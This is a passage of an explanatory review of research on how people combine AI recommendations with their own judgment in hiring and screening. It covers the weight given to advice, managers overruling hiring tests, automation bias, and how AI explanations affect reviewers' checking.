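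Employers would find the test harder to run than hospitals do. No two CVs are identical, so an employer would have to pair applicants who received the same score from the software. It would also need outcomes for both members of each pair, but it has them only for people it hired. It could still check whether, of two hires with the same score, the one the interviewer rated higher later did better. But if the interviewer's rating decided who was hired, nearly all the hires will have high ratings, and the test could easily miss real knowledge that the interviewer has. The test also needs a lot of data, since only 44 of the hospitals' 1,000 pairs were informative.

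### How far people move towards advice

Even a person with useful knowledge has to give the AI's opinion the right weight. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with human advisers. In the standard experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

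(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who estimates a distance at 200 miles, hears an adviser say 300 and settles on 237 has moved 37% of the way towards the advice, which is a typical weight to give it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 37% of the way when they knew nothing about the adviser's quality, 32% when the description suggested a poor adviser, and 48% when it suggested a good one.

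Giving each opinion a weight of 50% is right only if both are equally good. Researchers often treat 50% as the rational weight because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either. If the AI has a validity of 0.50, the person has a validity of 0.30, and their opinions correlate at 0.3, the AI's opinion should get about 73% of the weight. The table shows the validity the person would reach at different weights, assuming both opinions are on the same scale.

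| Weight the person gives the AI | Validity of the final judgment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| 32% | 0.44 |
| 37% | 0.46 |
| 48% | 0.49 |
| 73% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

A person who moves 37% of the way toward the AI's judgment improves a great deal, from 0.30 to 0.46, but still does worse than the AI alone. Even giving the AI 48% of the weight, as people do with advisers they believe to be good, leaves them slightly short of it. This is augmentation without synergy. The person has useful information, so the shortfall comes only from giving the AI too little weight.

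*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two of the reasons psychologists have suggested for why people discount advice. People stay too close to the number they thought of first, and they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

People can give good advice too little weight even when they are told how accurate the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers of varying quality. They compared each participant's final answers with the best that participant could have given with the information available. Participants relied more on the better advisers, and the advice generally made them more accurate. But they gave their own judgments too much weight and lost much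 of the possible gain. The same happened in a second experiment, where participants were told how accurate both they and the adviser were. The loss was especially large with the better advisers.

People do not seem to treat a large disagreement as a special warning either. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) asked participants to estimate how much of a display was orange and how much was blue, then showed them a machine's estimate. Most often, participants averaged the two estimates in the same way however far apart they were, although some trusted the machine less when its estimate was far from their own and others trusted it more.

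Judging dots and colours is very different from hiring, and a recruiter who must say yes or no can't move 37% of the way towards the advice. The closest equivalent is to side with the AI in only some disagreements. Participants in these experiments also gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A recruiter who sees the AI's score first may start from that score and adjust too little.

### Adding another opinion to the AI's advice

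*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of adding a second adviser. Online workers had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave a recommendation on each of 20 reviews and got 15 right. Some participants also saw the opinion of another worker, who had judged the same reviews without the AI.

In the first experiment, with 428 participants, the second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and they often took longer. In a second experiment, with 516 participants, some were told that the second opinion came from another AI. The effects were similar whatever the stated source, and accuracy fell in two of the four versions.

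When a second opinion disagreed with the AI, participants doubted the AI more, but the disagreement didn't help them see who was right. In Lu and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant followed a correct recommendation about 87% of the time with no second opinion, and 67% of the time when a worker who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it. For a wrong recommendation, the figure fell from 79% to 55%. The two drops are similar, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

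The result is weaker evidence about good second opinions than it may seem. Lu and colleagues chose the extra opinions by how often they agreed with the AI, and some came from workers who agreed with it on only 30% of the reviews. Because the question was yes-or-no, those workers could have been right on at most five of the about 14 reviews in 20 where they disagreed with the AI. Even if they were right every time they agreed with it, their accuracy could not have been above 55%. Participants would have done best to ignore these workers' opinions, but had no way to know that.

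A third experiment let participants choose whether to get a second opinion. Those who asked for one followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may also differ from those who don't. Still, it makes sense to seek another opinion only in doubtful cases, since it is more likely to do harm in the others.

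### The record across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It converts their 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

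People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse, by 0.23. If results follow a bell curve, that puts the average combined performance at about the 41st percentile of what the better one achieves alone. The average hides large differences:

| Group of results | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
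| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |

Selection means choosing among set options, and in most of the evidence on hiring and admissions, the score alone does better than people alone. Both features are typical of the tasks where combining people and AI produced the worst results.

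Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

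Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated and that the final answer is right whenever both are right. The person and the AI would then disagree on 48 of every 100 hotel reviews, with one of them right each time. Participants settled about 60% of these disagreements correctly, less than the 69% they would have achieved by always siding with the AI. In the bird task, participants settled about 86% of disagreements correctly, more than the 61% they would have achieved by always trusting themselves.

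A fixed habit of discounting advice could produce a similar pattern, even if people couldn't tell when to trust the AI. For example, someone might always give the AI a weight of 37%. If the AI has a validity of 0.50 and the person 0.30, the combined judgment has a validity of 0.46, which is lower than the AI's alone. If the validities are swapped, the combined judgment reaches 0.52, slightly higher than the person's alone. Both explanations may be partly true.

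The experiments are fairly old, and the loss may have shrunk since. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the review found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the AI in the review was also of an older kind than today's chatbots.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduced that loss to 0.20. Better AI has evidently not removed the problem, although many of these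 studies must have used models well behind the current ones because peer review takes time.

The estimate of the loss comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others never measured the AI alone. The researchers also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. But the result agrees with the earlier review, which was done by hand, so it is unlikely that extraction errors produced it.

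Employers' evidence may have the same gap. In *Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan's press release about the earlier review, Vaccaro said many organisations may be overestimating how well their systems work.

### Would a different arrangement do better?

These averages cover only the narrow range of arrangements that researchers chose to test. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, combinations also did better when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

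The method also makes combinations look a little worse than they are, because it compares each one with whichever did better in that experiment, people alone or AI alone. If the two are about equally good, the higher score was probably partly luck, which sets the bar too high for the combination. This matters little when the AI leads by 73% to 55%, but it could explain some of the small losses. An organisation that doesn't know whether people or AI would do better also can't simply choose the better one.

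A more serious objection is that few of the experiments used experts who knew something the AI did not. Participants who judge a hotel review usually see the same text as the AI, which is when, mathematically, a weaker opinion has the least chance to help. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people had extra information. Participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI. Both had a table of facts about each house, but only the participants saw a photograph. Together they did better than either did alone. In another experiment, with images, the people and the AI had different abilities instead of different information, and again the combination did best.

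Hiring looks more like the house-price task, since an interviewer meets the applicant and the software may have only a file. But the interviewer's extra information may not be useful. The Monash recruiters had recordings while the software had only transcripts, and the recruiters' scores still added almost nothing.

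## What happens when people may overrule the score?

An interviewer's extra information may add little on average but still decide a few cases. Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book. A formula predicts a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to have learned about them from past cases, but any sensible person who heard about this one would lower the estimate, because the professor will probably stay home.

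Meehl also worried that people who may make exceptions will see broken legs too often. A broken leg is easy to confirm, and everyone agrees that it keeps people at home. A recruiter's reasons for overruling a score are usually weaker, such as an applicant's flat voice on the phone or a job they left after a year, but they feel decisive at the time.

Suppose a score gives the right yes-or-no answer for 70 of 100 applicants, and a recruiter knows a decisive fact about two of the 30 it gets wrong. Overruling the score in those two cases raises the number of right answers to 72. If the recruiter also overrules it in 18 other cases, on hunches no better than chance, about 13 of those overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one and about five do the reverse, so the total falls to about 64. An override is worth making only if the score is more likely to be wrong than right about that applicant,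 and such applicants are rarer when the score is more accurate.

### The record of 15 firms

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) used records from 15 firms to find out which kind of override managers mostly make. The firms all hired for the same low-skilled service job, which the researchers could not name but compare to data entry, call-centre work and marking standardised tests. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. The outside company that supplied it had used earlier workers' answers and performance to work out which answers predicted success. It rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

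The main measure was how long workers stayed in the job. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and the firms had first paid for up to several weeks of training. Among workers who left, greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows stayed 18 days longer than reds.

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare how workers' time in the job changed at locations that had started testing with how it changed over the same period at locations that had not. The test lengthened the average stay by just over 25% and raised the share of new workers who lasted a year by 7.5 percentage points. Managers could overrule the test throughout, so these are the gains from augmentation, and the test alone might have done better. Firms that expect a test to help them are more likely to buy one, so other employers might gain less.

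#### Counting overrides

Hoffman and colleagues count an override each time a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool goes unhired, or hires a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. They divide this count by the highest number of overrides possible with the same applicants and number of jobs.

| The manager hires | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
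| 3 greens | 0 | 0% |
| 2 greens, 1 yellow | 1 yellow × 4 unhired greens = 4 | 22% |
| 1 green, 2 yellows | 2 yellows × 5 unhired greens = 10 | 56% |
| 3 yellows | 3 yellows × 6 unhired greens = 18 | 100% |

The division makes managers comparable. Without it, someone with few green applicants and many jobs to fill would look like a rebel.

The average rate in the data was also 22%. A manager who ignored the colours and chose at random from a typical pool would have a rate of about 32%, so managers took some notice of the test but often overruled it.

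#### Private knowledge or error

A manager who often overrules the test may know a lot about the applicants or may have poor judgment. Hoffman and colleagues separate the two by looking at how long the hires stay. If managers overrule the test only when they know something it leaves out, those who overrule it most know the most, and their hires should stay longest. If many overrides come from prejudice or mistaken hunches, those managers' hires should leave soonest. To make the comparison fair, the researchers compared managers at the same location, where there were nearly seven on average, and adjusted for the number of applicants, the mix of colour ratings on the test and the share hired.

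Managers who overruled the test more made worse hires. A manager whose override rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about six days less on a 99-day stay.

The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. The estimates imply that it lengthened the average stay by about 26% at a location with a typical override rate, by 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher, and by 45% where it was one standard deviation lower.

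Hoffman and colleagues also tracked some applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How much the firms' records can show

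Nobody randomly assigned these managers more or less freedom, and they may have differed in other ways. A careless manager might overrule the test often and also choose badly among the greens, in which case a ban on overrides would recover only part of the loss. The records also leave out job offers, so if every green turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow, the hire looks like an override. The result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which supplied 84% of hires, but greens can turn down offers there too. The comparison with passed-over applicants has a selective labels problem because it includes only those whom a manager eventually hired, and they may have been better than those nobody ever hired.

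Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had figures for output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and these showed no sign that managers who made more overrides got faster workers. But workers rated green were no faster than those rated red either. The evidence against overrides is therefore mostly about turnover, and the test's maker advertised the test as a way to reduce turnover.

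The jobs were also unusually simple. Each worker did one task alone, and the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes or to judge who would suit a team. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's private knowledge may be worth more in skilled and complex work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, likewise warns against concluding from such studies that less discretion is always better.

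Even in these jobs, some overrides may have helped, but the managers who made more of them made more bad ones than their good ones could offset. Overrides should help when the person knows a checkable fact that the score could not have included and that greatly affects the outcome. A recruiter might learn that an applicant cannot work the required night shift, or a lender adjusting a credit model might hear that the borrower's main customer has gone bankrupt. Overrides should also help when the job has changed since the score's makers collected their data. An employer with enough past cases can test for such knowledge as Alur and colleagues did with the emergency doctors.

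### Dropping a score after seeing it err

Managers can also reject a score altogether. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how well past students had done, using facts from their applications. A statistical model given the same facts made predictions that correlated at 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions.

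The first experiment divided 361 participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and saw the right answers, one saw the model's 15 predictions and the right answers, one did both, and one had no practice. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. On average, they would have earned $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing themselves.

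Participants who had watched the model make predictions were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had just seen it do better than they did. The same happened in a task where the model's errors were about half as large as the participants' own, although in one of the two runs of that task, the drop among people who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance. It also happened when participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, so pride in their own judgment can't fully explain the effect.

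Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because participants had heard that it was sophisticated and then saw its predictions miss by about 23 places out of 100. But their own predictions missed by about 27, and in that experiment seeing this did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. People who had watched the model ended up about equally confident in it and in themselves, yet most still bet on their own predictions.

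Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seemed to find the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The two findings are compatible because participants with no practice in the admissions experiment also trusted the model more than themselves, and this preference disappeared once they had seen it make mistakes. An employer that tests its managers' attitudes on the day it installs the software may get a misleadingly good result.

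#### A little control

The same three researchers then looked for a way to keep people using a model they knew to be imperfect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 participants predicted school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. All knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles.

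In a later experiment with 816 people, participants were more likely to accept a model if they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. 47% accepted a model they could not change, compared with 71% when they could move its predictions by up to ten percentiles, 71% when the limit was five, and 68% when it was two. Those with a limit of ten moved the predictions by only five on average. People who could adjust the model did better than those who could not, mainly because more of them used it.

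An adjustment of two percentiles is too small for cases like Meehl's example, though. If an applicant is about to move abroad, the recruiter needs to be able to reject the applicant, not just lower the score slightly. The experiment shows how to get people to accept a good model with a small loss of accuracy, but not how to let them correct the model when it is badly wrong.

### Aversion to current AI

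The models in these experiments were simple formulas, and people have since become used to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments. On average, people responded to AI about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourably than to the alternative. The gap was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

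Hiring may be slower to change. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) summarises a review of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need to treat the case as unique. Many recruiters would say every applicant is unique, so they may keep resisting a score even after accepting that it is accurate.

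Mistakes still put people off generative AI, but only modestly in the one experiment that measured the effect in money. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults a tool that drew ten diagrams from written instructions and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, while a use was worth an average of 45, 35 and 25 cents at the success rates shown. Bids therefore fell much less than the tool's value did, although participants had to write their own instructions and may have expected to do worse than the demonstration.

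That is hard to reconcile with people abandoning a tool after its first mistakes. But Anthis and colleagues did not show participants a person making the same errors, so the experiment does not show whether people still forgive a person more readily than a tool, which was the central finding in 2015. None of this later work followed recruiters who had seen a score turn out to be wrong about people they hired.

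### Caps, written reasons and track records

An employer can try to keep the good overrides and prevent the bad ones by limiting how many a manager makes, asking for reasons, or checking how past ones turned out.

*Caps* on overrides have the most evidence behind them, though it comes from theory and the laboratory. Hoffman and colleagues cite a model by the economist Alex Frankel in which, under some conditions, a firm does best by capping the number of exceptions. A cap should make managers save their overrides for their strongest cases. Dietvorst and colleagues tested one, with disappointing results. Participants who could change any ten of 20 predictions as much as they liked chose the model as often as those who could change every prediction slightly. But in one of the two experiments reported in full, their predictions were no more accurate than those of people who had to use the model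 unchanged or not at all. They used seven or eight of their ten changes on average, and many were large.

The experiment let people change up to half the predictions, so we can infer little from it about a manager who may overrule the score once in 20 hires. Limiting the size of each change worked better in the laboratory, but a hiring decision is yes or no. The nearest equivalent is letting a recruiter move applicants a few places up or down a ranking, which changes the outcome only for those near the cut-off. An employer could allow such moves freely and add a small quota of full overrides for cases where the recruiter knows a decisive fact that the score leaves out. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limits could demoralise managers and waste what the well-informed ones know.

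Requiring *written reasons* for overruling the score could plausibly help, but neither research team tested it. Written reasons let a second person distinguish "cannot work nights" from "did not seem keen", and the effort of writing them may discourage casual overrides. It may also discourage good ones, because a busy recruiter has an incentive to follow a score that looks wrong if only overruling it requires an explanation. Asking for a short reason on a sample of all decisions, whether they follow or overrule the score, would avoid this.

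Checking managers' *track records* takes little beyond data that many large employers already hold. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out, tying their pay more closely to those results, or restricting only the managers who overrule the score most. They did not test these policies, and a single manager's record is noisy. The managers in their data made about 200 hires each. If nearly half of new workers last six months, luck alone will typically shift that share by 3.5 percentage points for a manager with that many hires. Introducing the test shifted it by only six points. A firm could therefore identify only very bad records this way, and a manager who makes five hires a year will never make enough of them for the record to be useful.

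A manager's track record also covers only the people the manager hired, not the green applicants the manager turned down, a problem known as selective labels. Hoffman and colleagues' comparison with passed-over applicants suggests a partial remedy. The firm can hire a few of the rejected greens at random and see whether they do better than the people who got the jobs.

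## Why do people stop checking a good recommendation?

The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study overruled a test too often. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of accepting whatever the software recommends, and they have more reason to do so as the software improves. A recruiter who checks 50 rejections and finds nothing wrong will probably look less closely at the next 50.

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automated cockpits and distinguished two kinds of error. Pilots make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the system gave no warning, and an *error of commission* when they follow wrong advice from the system, for example by shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire alert even though the other instruments look normal.

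A recruiter might overlook two jobs with impossible dates because the software did not flag them, or follow its recommendation to reject a nurse for having no licence when the licence is on the second page of the CV. If the software showed the reason for rejecting the nurse, the recruiter could check it against the CV. Showing reasons would not help with the dates, because the software did not flag a problem.

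In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* says early research on decision software concentrated on this kind of excessive trust, but the article focuses more on the risk that people now spoil good advice. One experiment with recruiters has been used as evidence for both problems.

### When checking stops being worth the effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a mathematical model of a reviewer who decides how hard to work. Each candidate is either good or not, and the AI gives the reviewer the probability *P* that the candidate is good. The reviewer can decide based on *P* alone, or investigate and find out for certain. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort of investigating subtracts *C*.

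Investigating therefore gives the reviewer 1 − *C*. Going along with the AI gives *P* for a candidate who looks good and 1 − *P* for one who looks poor. The reviewer investigates only if *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, the reviewer investigates a candidate with a 60% chance of being good but accepts one with a 90% chance without investigating. On average, one in ten candidates accepted at 90% will be poor.

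The AI's signal, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, and a number *a* sets how precise it is. If half of all candidates are good, then

*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) / (*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1))

and the AI alone is right with probability 1 − (½)^*a*. The table works this out for a *C* of 0.2.

| Precision (*a*) | AI alone is right | Candidates the reviewer investigates | Reviewer with AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
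| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | Almost 100% |

In the second row, *a* is 2, so *P* equals *s* and the signals are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reviewer skips the 40% of candidates with a signal below 0.2 or above 0.8. On average, the AI is wrong on a tenth of those, which makes four mistakes per 100 candidates.

In this model, decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because the reviewer investigates everyone. As the AI improves, the accuracy of decisions falls to a low of 95.6%, when the AI alone is right about 80% of the time, then rises again as the AI becomes accurate enough without the reviewer's help. Whether a 75% accurate AI leads to better decisions than an 87.5% accurate one depends on the cost of effort, *C*. When *C* is 0.2, decisions are very slightly more accurate with the better AI, but when *C* is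 0.1, they are 99.0% accurate with the weaker AI and 98.4% accurate with the better one.

The reviewer in the model has good reason to check a better AI less. After subtracting the reviewer's effort, the average candidate is worth 0.80 to the reviewer with a useless AI, 0.84 with the 75% AI and 0.91 with the 87.5% AI. A better AI hurts the employer only if the employer minds mistakes more than the reviewer does or doesn't count the reviewer's time.

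The model also assumes that people who investigate always find the correct answer. Dell'Acqua assumed this to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that the same tension would remain without it. That is right, but joint accuracy then dips at a different level of AI accuracy. Suppose an investigation gives the correct answer only 80% of the time. Joint accuracy starts at 80% with a useless AI and falls to 75% with an AI that is right 65% of the time alone. It returns to 80% with the 75% AI and rises to 89% with the 87.5% AI. In that case, an employer choosing between the last two should buy the more accurate one.

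### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, with instructions to invite everyone whose maths was good enough and ignore everything else. The applications used data on real people in an OECD survey of adult skills. The survey had tested their numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for each application, including those the recruiters rejected.

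One group of recruiters had no AI. Each of the others had a model that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that was always right. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was. The recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results below cover the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

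| AI | Seconds per application | Clicks | Decisions that matched the AI | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 8.1 | – | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Always correct | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% model spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They also clicked to reveal slightly more of each application, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

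The evidence that the extra time produced better decisions is weak. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point between the two imperfect models, a gap that would arise by chance about half the time. The groups differed more on a score that also counts confidence. It runs from 1, for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence, to 10, for a right decision made with extreme confidence. If the two models were equally helpful, a gap as large as the one on this score would arise 5% to 6% of the time. But an employer that only sends out invitations and rejections gains nothing when its recruiter is more confident in the correct ones.

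#### Keep them alert, or remove them

Dell'Acqua concludes that firms should design AI to keep people attentive, even if that makes the AI less accurate. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same results and recommends taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The recruiters were right about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the weaker model and 74% with the better one. Following the better model every time would have made them right 85% of the time.

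Recruiters' rates of agreement with the AI support Collins. Recruiters with the 85% model overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applications. To end up with 74 right answers, they must have changed about 18 right answers to wrong ones and corrected about eight mistakes. Even the recruiters with the flawless benchmark overruled it 15% of the time, although they had heard that it was right in more than 99% of cases.

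The reviewers seem to have looked briefly and then trusted their own impression, so they can hardly have been following the AI blindly. This suggests that a reviewer can be inattentive and still overrule the AI too often. In Dell'Acqua's model, overruling the AI cannot hurt, because a reviewer who investigates is always right, so the pair can never do worse than the AI alone. But in the experiment, the pair did 11 points worse.

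Dell'Acqua compares recruiters with a better AI to recruiters with a weaker one, which is the useful comparison for an employer that must have a person decide. Collins compares the recruiters to the AI alone, as an employer free to choose between them would. The gap in Collins's comparison is also much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

The task favoured the software, though. Only numeracy counted, and the applications came from the same survey used to build the models, so the recruiters probably had little information that the models lacked. An attentive recruiter could help more after learning a decisive fact from a phone call.

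Collins also doubts that the better model's accuracy caused the difference between the groups. The instructions described that model as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Perhaps the stronger praise made recruiters relax, in which case a firm could keep the better model and describe it more modestly. Collins would like the experiment repeated with the wordings mixed across the two models, and expects the effect on time to hold up better than the effect on accuracy.

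HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* notes that Dell'Acqua does not recommend responding to the result by buying worse software. It suggests marking borderline cases as uncertain or asking people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation.

### Explanations can persuade people to stop checking

A common proposal for keeping reviewers alert is to have the AI give its reasons. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for technology projects with a social purpose. They drew 48 submissions at random from the 531 in a 2024 competition on health equity. Of the 228 screeners, 72 had experience of MIT Solve's work and 156 were students or recent graduates. Each had to pass or fail submissions while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

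Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 on each criterion, or the same recommendations with written reasons. MIT Solve's staff regarded three of the five criteria as factual. One was whether the project had reached the prototype stage. The other two criteria called for judgment. One was whether the submission was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation.

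| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a criterion needing judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Screeners passed 68% of submissions without AI, 62% when they saw only its recommendations, and 57% when they also saw reasons. The AI passed 42%, because the researchers had set its cut-off to reject more than half.

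The written reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a submission on a matter of judgment, the kind of recommendation screeners were least likely to agree with on their own. Those reasons are also the hardest to check. A screener can look for a prototype in the application, but can't confirm from it whether an idea is good enough. GPT-4's reasons were plausible text that accompanied its recommendation, not a record of how it reached it. They influenced experts about as much as they influenced students.

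#### Which rejections the screeners overturned

Following the AI more often would improve decisions if the AI were usually right. Lane and colleagues checked this against quality ratings from outside experts. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendations chose better submissions than screeners with no AI. The versions of the paper differ on whether screeners who also saw the AI's reasons chose better than those with no AI. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI chose better than screeners without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version, in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions and the reasons led screeners to reject more of the submissions that the experts thought should go forward. In every version, adding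 reasons brought no gain over the recommendation alone.

Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, described in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* how screeners responded when the AI recommended rejecting a submission that the experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the recommendation passed the submission anyway 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw written reasons.

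Across all the submissions that the AI recommended failing, screeners who saw only its recommendations overruled it about 40% of the time, compared with 80% when it was wrong. Screeners who also saw its reasons overruled it about 35% of the time overall and 40% when it was wrong, which is hardly better than choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. These figures come from different accounts of the experiment and may not match exactly, and Ayoubi did not say how many submissions the figures for wrong recommendations cover.

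The experts' ratings are also only opinions, given before anyone knew which projects would succeed. If experts and unaided screeners both favor a certain kind of project, Lane and colleagues would count that shared preference as good judgment. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A newer one might make fewer wrong rejections, but it would probably also write more convincing reasons for the ones it still made.

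#### Reasons that are quick to check

In a large 2026 experiment, described in an abstract on ScienceToStartup, AI-written explanations made people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong, without making their decisions more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* summarises research in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the task, but those overrides were no more accurate.

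Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations can reduce blind trust when they make mistakes quicker to find. Their account, which resembles Dell'Acqua's model, is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of an earlier reading test in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the test, so people accepted the AI's answer.

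In the model, a useful explanation lowers *C*. A recruiter can verify "No nursing licence: see the qualifications section on page two" in seconds. "Lacks strategic vision" only makes the rejection sound better founded, because the recruiter would still have to read the whole file to check it. Software that has to give reasons should therefore point to a passage in the application wherever it can. In the MIT Solve experiment, however, reasons for factual rejections made no clear difference to how often screeners agreed.

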